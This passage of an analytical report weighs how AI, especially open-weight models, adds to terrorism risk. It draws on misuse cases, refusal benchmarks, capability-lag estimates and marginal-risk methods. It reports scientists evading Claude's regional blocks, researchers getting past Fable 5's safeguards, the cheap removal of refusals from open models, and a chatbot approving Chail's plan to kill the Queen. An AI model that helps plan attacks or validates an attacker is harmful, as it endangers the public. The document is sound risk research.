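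The number of cases in which an attacker used a chatbot will also grow as chatbots become more common, even if the chatbots don't help any of the attackers. The European Union recorded 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, including those that failed or that police foiled. If half of the attackers had been ordinary chatbot users, investigators could have found a chatbot history in about 22 of these cases. Most people who use a chatbot for homework or recipes will also ask it about whatever else they are planning.

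Some lists define the use of AI very loosely. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a report by MEMRI, an organisation that monitors extremist media. One prominent example is the man who drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025 and killed 14 people. His connection with AI was a pair of smart glasses he had used to film the street on an earlier visit. An ordinary camera would have worked just as well, but counting an attack like this as AI-assisted terrorism would add 14 deaths to the total.

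Breaking Defense points out that terrorists kill thousands of people every year with conventional guns and explosives, so the 70 deaths would be a small part of the total even if AI had caused them all. It still regards more effective conventional attacks as the most likely danger from AI, and criticises AI developers for concentrating on CBRN weapons.

### Scientists who used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report on its hacking cases also describes five biological cases. According to McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the users were working scientists who had evaded the controls that block Claude in certain regions and disguised the purpose of their research. Their subjects included bird flu, venom toxins and the family of viruses that causes smallpox. One wanted help with a grant application for research into making a mosquito-borne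 virus more transmissible. Anthropic identified about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity.

Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not assert that the scientists intended harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* quotes the company's view that the cases "provide evidence of capability" without demonstrating that anyone would use it to make weapons. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries. Someone who evades a regional block probably works where Anthropic does not offer Claude, perhaps in a state weapons programme or in a university department that wanted a better tool than it could get legally.

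These cases are about expert uplift, because a scientist who applies for grants already has training, colleagues and probably a laboratory. Claude could save him time but would rarely give him an ability he lacked. If the work was for weapons, the most likely beneficiary was a government. The suspect in the anthrax letters was also a working scientist, so a lone attacker could come from the same profession. But a lone attacker would have to hide his project from his employer, and applying for a grant would disclose it to a funding body.

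None of the five cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic says that all the misuse in the report, apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, took place on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable and Mythos, which are newer, have stricter limits on biological questions, which may have kept such users away. Some may also have used them without Anthropic noticing.

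### Efficiency or transformation

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argue in *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* (2026) that AI makes terrorists more efficient, but that there is little evidence it gives them new abilities. They think terrorists look for tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and seldom work at the frontier of knowledge. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed many of its bombs with the Memopark, a Swiss pocket timer that reminded motorists when their parking would expire. Al-Qaeda, by contrast, invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons and has never shown a serious ability to use them. Glazzard and colleagues accept that a chatbot speeds up research on a target, but point out that terrorists could already do that research from a laptop.

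CSIS reaches a similar conclusion and expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It notes that guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A group that tries something new and fails may lose members, money or its hiding place, so most groups stay with what works. CSIS predicts that low-level attackers will become modestly more competent, and adds that modest improvements matter where such people are already dangerous.

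The European figures can be used to estimate roughly how much difference better advice could make to attacks with ordinary weapons. About half of the 45 attacks in 2025 failed or were foiled, and the rest killed six people in total. Perfect help could therefore at most have doubled the number of completed attacks, and at the same number of deaths per attack, about 12 people would have died instead of six. To raise the total much further, AI would have to make each attack deadlier or persuade more people to attempt one. Help could increase the deaths per attack more for bombings than for knife attacks, since a bomb-maker's skill affects how many people he kills.

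The best evidence that efficiency can matter comes from an organised group, the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 of its former members. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that both of its factions have set up AI units, and that Islamic State has trained its commanders to get past chatbots' safeguards. Juelich writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that members used AI to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal and study failed attacks. A former commander told her that AI gives accuracy, whereas trial and error can be fatal.

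Juelich's interviews cover actual use, which hardly any other study has examined, but former members may misjudge or exaggerate how much AI helped. Boko Haram also has captured weapons, experienced fighters and places to practise, and a model's instructions for operating a heavy weapon are of little use to someone who doesn't have one. Juelich argues that small gains can accumulate into new abilities, such as arming drones, but says that none of these cases has yet amounted to the mass-casualty attacks that AI companies warn about.

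If terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, as the sceptics argue, that could also be a reason to expect them to adopt open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Such a model costs nothing to download and runs on a private computer, with no account and no developer who might read the conversation.

So far there is little sign that extremists have turned to AI models stripped of their safeguards. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported that it had found no evidence of extremists using the models apart from one extremist chatbot, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. This finding apparently refers only to stripped models, since the organisation's own tracker lists many plots involving others. One explanation is that ordinary chatbots are easier to use and often helpful enough. In November 2026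 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its staff asked. If those services begin to refuse more reliably, or report more users to the police, extremists will have more reason to run a model privately.

### Encouragement

AI could also lead to attacks by strengthening someone's wish to commit them. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and told it about his plan. He hurt nobody, and a court sentenced him to nine years for treason and other offences.

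Sarai responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin, but he had already formed the plan. Earlier that year he had applied for military and police jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. The judge found that he was also psychotic at the time. The chatbot may have kept him committed to the plan when a friend would have raised the alarm, though we cannot know whether he would have given it up otherwise.

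Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has warned that terrorists could build chatbots to deliberately draw users into extremism, as a recruiter would, according to GNET. CSIS thinks chatbots' influence on users may be the most socially significant effect of AI on terrorism, because a chatbot can validate a lonely person's grievances for months. It also cautions that most isolated people never become terrorists. Glazzard and colleagues doubt that anyone can automate radicalisation, which they describe as a messy process that depends on personal relationships.

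A model can encourage an attacker without any scientific ability, so restricting the release of only the most capable models would do little to prevent this. One example is the only extremist chatbot that Tech Against Terrorism found. ENTER.CO reports that a neo-Nazi built it from a model whose safeguards had been removed and charged $14.88 for access, a reference to neo-Nazi number codes. The only recorded extremist use of such a model therefore seems to have been ideological, with no known link to a weapon.

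### Cases that leave no record

Nearly all the recorded cases involve closed services, where use is easiest to detect, so the record may understate how much open-weight models contribute. OpenAI and Anthropic can search their users' conversations, and police can ask them for records. Someone who runs a model at home leaves traces only on his own computer, and investigators will see those only if they already have a reason to seize it.

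Suppose 100 plotters use a closed chatbot and another 100 run an open model privately, and investigators discover 40 of the first group and ten of the second. The record would contain four closed-model cases for every open-model case, even though plotters used both equally. These numbers are invented, and the true detection rates are unknown. The example shows only that a shortage of recorded open-model cases is weaker evidence of low use than it looks.

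Other omissions make AI seem more useful than it is. Someone whom a chatbot refuses, misleads or talks out of his plan may never come to police attention. The files overrepresent people who got far enough to attack or be arrested, so they would contain more cases in which AI helped than cases in which it didn't, even if the latter were much more common. Developers add further bias when they choose which cases to publish, as Anthropic did.

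Investigators might overlook a chatbot's part in a stabbing, but they would examine every device belonging to someone who had killed hundreds of people. The absence of any known AI-assisted attack on that scale is therefore more informative than the count of smaller ones. But the evidence covers only a few years, and much of it predates the current models.

### Predictions to test

Future attacks will be better evidence if people say beforehand what they expect. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper defines a major event as one that causes more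 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the five attacks described above comes close to either threshold. The Delhi bombing killed or injured a few dozen people, and the predictions don't cover conventional bombings.

Casper expects the harm to be biological, chemical or cyber, and he thinks a very large incident will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He says both predictions are fairly easy to make. He sees credible risks within months or a year or two, "if not now", and thinks an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by around Christmas 2026.

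The forecast about Christmas is the easiest to check because testers can run both models on the same tasks. The forecast about safeguards is harder to check because any closed model that had helped with an attack would look poorly safeguarded afterward. For a fair test, someone would have to rate the safeguards of the main closed models now, then look up the rating of the model the attacker used. If that rating was high, the forecast would have failed.

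The first AI-assisted attack to kill more than 50 people may also be conventional, which would fit the argument in Breaking Defense. That would challenge the developers' emphasis on CBRN weapons, but would not be evidence for or against predictions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Casper's definition also does not require the attacker to be alone. If an organised group used a closed model to carry out the first major event, that would confirm that AI can contribute to mass harm, but would be little help in deciding whether lone actors can do the same or whether developers should publish weights.

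## What changes when weights are published

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and one publishes its weights while the other sells access through a service. Both can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the other controls listed below work only if the model stays on the developer's servers.

### Six points of control

| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model on a private machine |
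|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Users can sometimes get past it | Anyone with the weights can remove it |
| Filtering | A classifier checks requests and answers | The user decides whether to run one |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for suspicious use | The developer sees nothing |
| Account bans | The developer can shut a user out | There is no account |
| Repair | The developer can fix a flaw for everyone at once | Old copies keep the flaw |
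| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Copies keep working |

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter requests, keep records and ban customers much as a closed developer can. An attacker can avoid these controls by choosing a lax host or running the model himself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore treats release as a permanent loss of the developer's controls, even if some hosts apply their own.

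The controls work better together than separately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a closed model answers one dangerous request in 100, and that each refused request carries a 5 per cent chance that the developer notices and bans the user. An attacker with one account then has about a 17 per cent chance of getting an answer before he is banned. Without monitoring, he would have a 63 per cent chance of getting one within 100 tries. But if he could open ten accounts, he would have an 84 per cent chance even with monitoring. Once he found a wording that worked, he could reuse it until the developer fixed the flaw.

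### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic, a closed developer, had to use the last two controls, repair and withdrawal. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, after learning that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws.

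The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) confirms the suspension and its end, and reports that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

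During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them before the order arrived, and nobody with a copy would have had to install the classifier.

The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a closed model within hours, but not that the withdrawal prevented any harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could have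 got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow failure.

The developer of an open-weight model has to find such problems before publishing the weights. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such care seems unusual. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open release and reviewed 37 families of models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy,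 2026) criticizes the American government's voluntary review of new models, which apparently excludes open-weight ones.

### How well refusals hold

Once a model's weights are public, removing its trained refusals is easy and inexpensive. In an interview RAND published in 2026, Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, described her team's tests of several open-weight models. She said the models' abilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could do it.

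A lone attacker may not need even that much skill, because other people share altered models. CBS News found more than 8,000 listed on one popular site. The count is weak evidence of how many are both capable and distinct, and removing a model's refusals can also make it less capable.

Guerra also thought that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not slow a state with a sophisticated weapons programme. If she is right, losing the safeguards would help lone attackers more than it would help the states that could do the most with a model.

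In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit that tracks AI-assisted plots, published a pilot test of how willing models are to help terrorists. It gave 23 open-weight models and four closed ones requests for such help and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The graders judged that about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a competent person could have found by searching the web.

The models refused 57 per cent of requests outright and answered another 15 per cent after warning that the request was dangerous. They refused about four in five requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or having AI agents plan and carry out operations. They complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a wish to cause harm, and with 42 per cent when the user gave a research purpose for the same requests.

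The sample included two models that other people had altered to remove their safety training, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, the remaining 25 failed to refuse about 39 per cent of the time. The altered models therefore helped between two and three times as often as a typical model with its safeguards intact. This difference is large, but smaller than one might expect, because the typical model already failed often.

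Among models with their safeguards intact, Tech Against Terrorism ranked Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. It found that whether a model was open or closed was not the main difference between safer and less safe models. The sample included only four closed models, too few to conclude much about closed models in general, but the results show that an open-weight developer can train a model to refuse well.

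The pilot has other limits. Tech Against Terrorism funded it and tested only 26 of the 152 types of misuse it had listed. The pilot graded the models' text and didn't check whether a person could have carried out the advice. Each model had one chance to answer each request, with no follow-up questions and no attempt to get past a refusal. A persistent user would probably have got more help, so Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as lower bounds.

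SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports a much clearer divide in biology. SecureBio gave 52 models 542 questions written by specialists, some about dangerous biology and others harmless. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused less than half. The two results are compatible because closed developers have put much of their effort into blocking help with biological weapons, while Tech Against Terrorism asked about many other things.

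SecureBio also found that closed developers can change their safeguards quickly. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began refusing almost 30 per cent more of the dangerous questions while answering as many of the harmless ones as before. In the same period, two other closed models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, began refusing fewer of the dangerous questions. A closed developer can tighten or loosen its safeguards for every user at once.

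### How far open models trail

Even without safeguards, a model's capabilities limit how much it can help someone cause harm. The most capable models have so far been closed. Researchers estimate how far open models trail by how long ago a closed model reached the same level.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of general ability. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. That comparison includes closed Chinese models, but many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

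AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in carrying out computer attacks, down from the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier, on the longer attacks. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

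The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, similarly judged GLM-5.2 to be close to Opus 4.6 at hacking and significantly below the strongest closed American models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found the model on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Those skills are only part of an attack, which may explain why the companies rated the model higher than CAISI did.

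Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and later published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results for the 32-step simulated attack described earlier. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Opus 4.6, released five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16 in AISI's earlier tests, which again suggests a lag of about that length. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

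UK AISI and CAISI also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in web-browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. However, the evaluators had turned off the filters on the American models to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of its attempts.

A lone attacker would face those filters if he used an American model through the ordinary service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. So GLM-5.2, though less capable, would have been more useful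 to someone without privileged access.

### What a lag buys

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. While only closed models have a given level of hacking ability, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and AISI estimates that an equally capable open model would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. Casper's forecast of around Christmas falls within that range. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large recent gains of closed ones.

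A delay of a few months helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A software company can often write a fix in days, although a hospital may take much longer to install it. Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while biological defences would take years even in the best case, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. If he is right, a four-month lag would end long before the defences were ready.

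The reviewers of Righetti's model put expected deaths from lone-actor epidemics at about 2,000 a year without AI and 8,000 with it, which allows a rough estimate of the value of delay in biology. If safeguards on closed models were perfect, the whole increase would depend on an open model becoming available. A four-month delay would then avoid a third of the 6,000 additional deaths expected each year, or about 2,000. That benefit is substantial but comes only once, because the yearly risk after the delay would be the same as if nobody had waited, unless someone had used the time to improve the defences.

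The delay would last only if every developer that reached the dangerous level kept its weights private.

### Who can run a very large model

Even when a large model's weights are published, most personal computers don't have enough memory to run it. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, which fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, leaves 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so someone would need 44 of them just to hold the compressed weights. Models of this kind use only a small fraction of their weights for each word they produce, but the computer still has to store them all because the next word may need different ones.

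Few individuals own such equipment, but many could rent it. The compressed weights would fit on eighteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each, and three servers with eight chips each would leave some working memory. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the three servers would cost $72 an hour. The imaginary lone attacker in Amazon's planning trial had a budget of $7,500, which would pay for about 100 hours. He would also need to know how to run a model across several servers, or have an AI agent that could set it up.

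Smaller models are cheaper to run. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, so a compressed copy needs about 375 gigabytes and fits on a single eight-chip server, which costs $24 an hour on the same assumption. The security firm Irregular ran the tests in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* on a copy it hosted itself.

A user who runs a published model on rented servers is subject to a little of the control that publication removes. The company that owns the servers has his payment details and can close his account, but it does not normally read what he does with a model he has installed, so it may have no reason to act.

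An attacker could avoid the technical work if someone else offered the altered model as a service. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence lets other companies host the model. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack, at the developers' advertised prices, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A host willing to serve criminals might charge more, but an individual could afford the computing costs alone. The customer would have to trust the host, which could keep records, cheat him or be a police operation.

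The hardware barrier also weakens as smaller models improve. In February 2026, Alibaba released a hosted Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Epoch AI scores it at 144.9, almost the same as the 144.7 it gives Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model in August 2025. A compressed model of that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on one gaming graphics card. In November, the programmer Willison (2026) described running a newer Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, on his laptop.

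However, Opus 4.1 was not the most capable model of its time. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small Qwen model was at least ten months behind the frontier, though this estimate is rough because the scores' margins of error are several points wide. A lone attacker limited to his own computer would therefore wait longer for a given level of general ability than one who could rent servers and use the largest open models. Small models also tend to store fewer facts, so a small model that matches a larger one's overall score may still be less useful for specialised biology.

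### Imperfect control

The controls on closed models often fail, though the comparison so far has assumed they work. The French-speaking activist described earlier used access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases evaded its regional blocks. Attackers can also lie about their purpose, which made the models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot much more helpful. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a single method that gets past Fable 5's safeguards on a wide range of hacking tasks. It aims to make such methods hard to find and to detect their use quickly.

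Closed weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers is harder to steal from, but one theft would be enough, because nobody can recall stolen weights either. Whether a theft helped lone attackers would depend on the thief, since a government might well keep the model for itself, while a criminal or an activist might publish it.

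A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Axios reports that researchers at Graphistry suspected Z.ai of building GLM-5.2 partly this way, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They have not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If large-scale distillation works, keeping weights private is not enough to preserve the lag, which also depends on how well closed developers can detect customers who are collecting answers to train a rival.

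How much publication adds therefore depends on how often closed models already help attackers. Suppose that a determined lone attacker has a probability *c* of getting the help he needs from closed models, and that no equally capable open model exists yet. Publishing one raises that probability to nearly 1, which multiplies it by about 1/*c*. He becomes about 20 times as likely to get the help if *c* is 0.05, but only 1.25 times as likely if *c* is 0.8. SecureBio's results suggest that *c* is low for dangerous biology on the best-protected closed models, while Tech Against Terrorism's suggest that it is much higher for planning an attack or avoiding the police. Publishing an equally capable model would then make more difference to someone trying to make a virus than to someone planning a shooting.

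## How the risk added by one more open model is measured

Publishing a model adds the most risk when attackers can't already get equally good help elsewhere. A developer has to estimate the added risk before release, because it can't act on the estimate afterwards.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their test from computer security, where engineers work out how someone might attack a system before they decide how to protect it. The analyst takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

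1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

One of their examples is the search for flaws in software. Hackers had free tools for this long before 2024. Defenders used similar tools, paid outsiders to report flaws, and layered their protections so that one flaw would not expose everything. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to automate the search, and they judged the added risk low. They assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them.

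That assumption is now weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for around $1,000. Defenders had found the flaws first, but this did not protect users still waiting for the update.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. A 2023 study of biological risk left out four of the steps, including the estimate of existing risk. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, but that it can't show on its own that open models make society less safe. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, calls one MIT study "a cautionary tale" about leaving out the comparison with closed models and web search.

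The US government used the same idea in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported on models with widely available weights. NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter states that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN weapons than the internet did. It repeatedly cites RAND's small planning trial. It calls the added risk of cyberattacks uncertain, partly because hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years and hackers might not bother to switch from them. NTIA also recommended more auditing, and observed that the abilities of closed models were a good guide to what open models could do later, which was a reason to expect its finding about CBRN weapons to go out of date.

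### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before publishing the model's weights in August 2025. OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do after a capable attacker had modified it. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused dangerous requests. Those figures describe the model as released, but an attacker can change it by fine-tuning (training it further).

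Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger of the two gpt-oss models to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. They then trained one version, with web access, to do better at biology, and another at hacking.

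They used four main biology tests and compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3.

| What the test covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
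| Written answers about the stages of making a biological weapon | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Significantly better than all three |

SecureBio ran four further biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

The hacking tests consisted of competition puzzles and five simulated computer networks. Fine-tuning barely helped, and removing the model's refusals gained nothing because it had never refused the hacking tasks. The model scored below o3 throughout, and neither model could take over any of the networks without hints. Most of its failures came from poor execution rather than a lack of knowledge, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too early.

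The fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better overall than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its High level for biology. Other open models came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was available. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

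OpenAI acknowledges that its comparison of gpt-oss with other open models was unequal. It did not fine-tune the other models for harm or give them the same tools, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from them. The tests therefore made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to those models than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little risk. But the open models already available may have been more dangerous than their scores suggested.

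A better objection is that averaging the biology tests would hide an improvement in troubleshooting. In the fourth test, experts described laboratory procedures they had used themselves and asked what had gone wrong. Even before the harmful fine-tuning, gpt-oss beat every other open model on this test by more than chance would explain. It still fell short of human experts. Amodei expects AI to be most dangerous as a troubleshooter, and the failures in the Active Site trial suggest that beginners badly need one. If troubleshooting is the weak stage in an attacker's project, an improvement there matters more than equal scores on the other tests.

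The Active Site trial gives some independent reassurance. Its volunteers could use o3, among other models, and got no detectable help from AI with the core tasks. An open model of about the same ability was therefore unlikely to give many beginners the skills of a virologist.

OpenAI had an interest in the result, since it was deciding whether to release its own product, but it was unusually thorough. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such fine-tuning tests reported before release. The study still completes only part of the six-step test. It measures what the model can do but covers little about existing defences or how easily new ones could counter the risk. Wallace and colleagues say they treated test scores as the only influence on marginal risk.

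The scores don't account for the cost of running a model. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion weights, which compress to roughly 60 gigabytes, so it can run on a single data-centre chip. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights and needs several chips. A company with its own servers may find the two interchangeable, but a person working alone would find gpt-oss much easier to run. The release of gpt-oss may therefore have helped lone attackers more than it helped anyone else.

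### What to compare a model with

The size of the added risk depends on what the attacker would otherwise use. Suppose that a new open model gives someone a 10 per cent chance of completing a difficult task. The increase due to the model is the difference between that 10 per cent and the chance they would have had without it.

| What he would otherwise use | Chance of success | Increase from the new model |
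|---|---|---|
| The internet without AI | 5% | 5 points |
| A closed model with safeguards | 6% | 4 points |
| The best existing open model, with its refusals removed | 9% | 1 point |

Human uplift trials use the internet as their baseline because they test whether AI helps at all. For a developer deciding whether to publish weights or sell access, the closed model is the right comparison if no open model already gives similar help. If the existing open model in the table is public, a sensible attacker will use it, and withholding the new model lowers his chance of success by only one percentage point.

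People can therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the release. Those who say open models have nearly doubled the danger are comparing 9 per cent with 5, while those who say the next release hardly matters are comparing 10 with 9.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that did not refuse. They treated it as the upper limit of what an attacker could get from the ordinary version by evading its safeguards or splitting a dangerous question into harmless ones. This in effect assumes that a closed model's safeguards achieve nothing. If they do achieve something, publishing gpt-oss added more risk relative to o3 than the study suggests. The assumption made little difference for hacking, because the ordinary o3 refused less than 1 per cent of the time.

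An open release can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to examine because their developers monitor and restrict use. NTIA cites a case in which researchers discovered a way to evade safeguards on Meta's Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. A comparison of test scores leaves out any such harm because it assumes the release doesn't affect the closed model.

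### How small additions accumulate

Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, and each release raises the risk by 10 per cent over the level left by the one before. After ten releases, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the starting level. Twenty-one releases would multiply it by more than seven, which is the size of the increase in Righetti's epidemic scenario.

If a regulator blocked any release that added more than 15 per cent to the risk, ten models that each added 10 per cent would all pass. Together they would multiply the risk by about 2.6, yet a single model that did the same would be blocked. If the regulator instead fixed the baseline before the first release and allowed a total increase of 50 per cent, the fifth release would exceed the limit, since 1.1⁵ is about 1.6. This rule would also be unfair, because the fifth developer would be blocked while the first four, who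 had each raised the risk by the same proportion, would not.

Wallace and colleagues give the same warning at the end of their study, advising developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of open releases reaches a dangerous level without any one of them being a clear leap. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed the level at which a release is acceptable. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, wrote the framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes some of the most capable open models.

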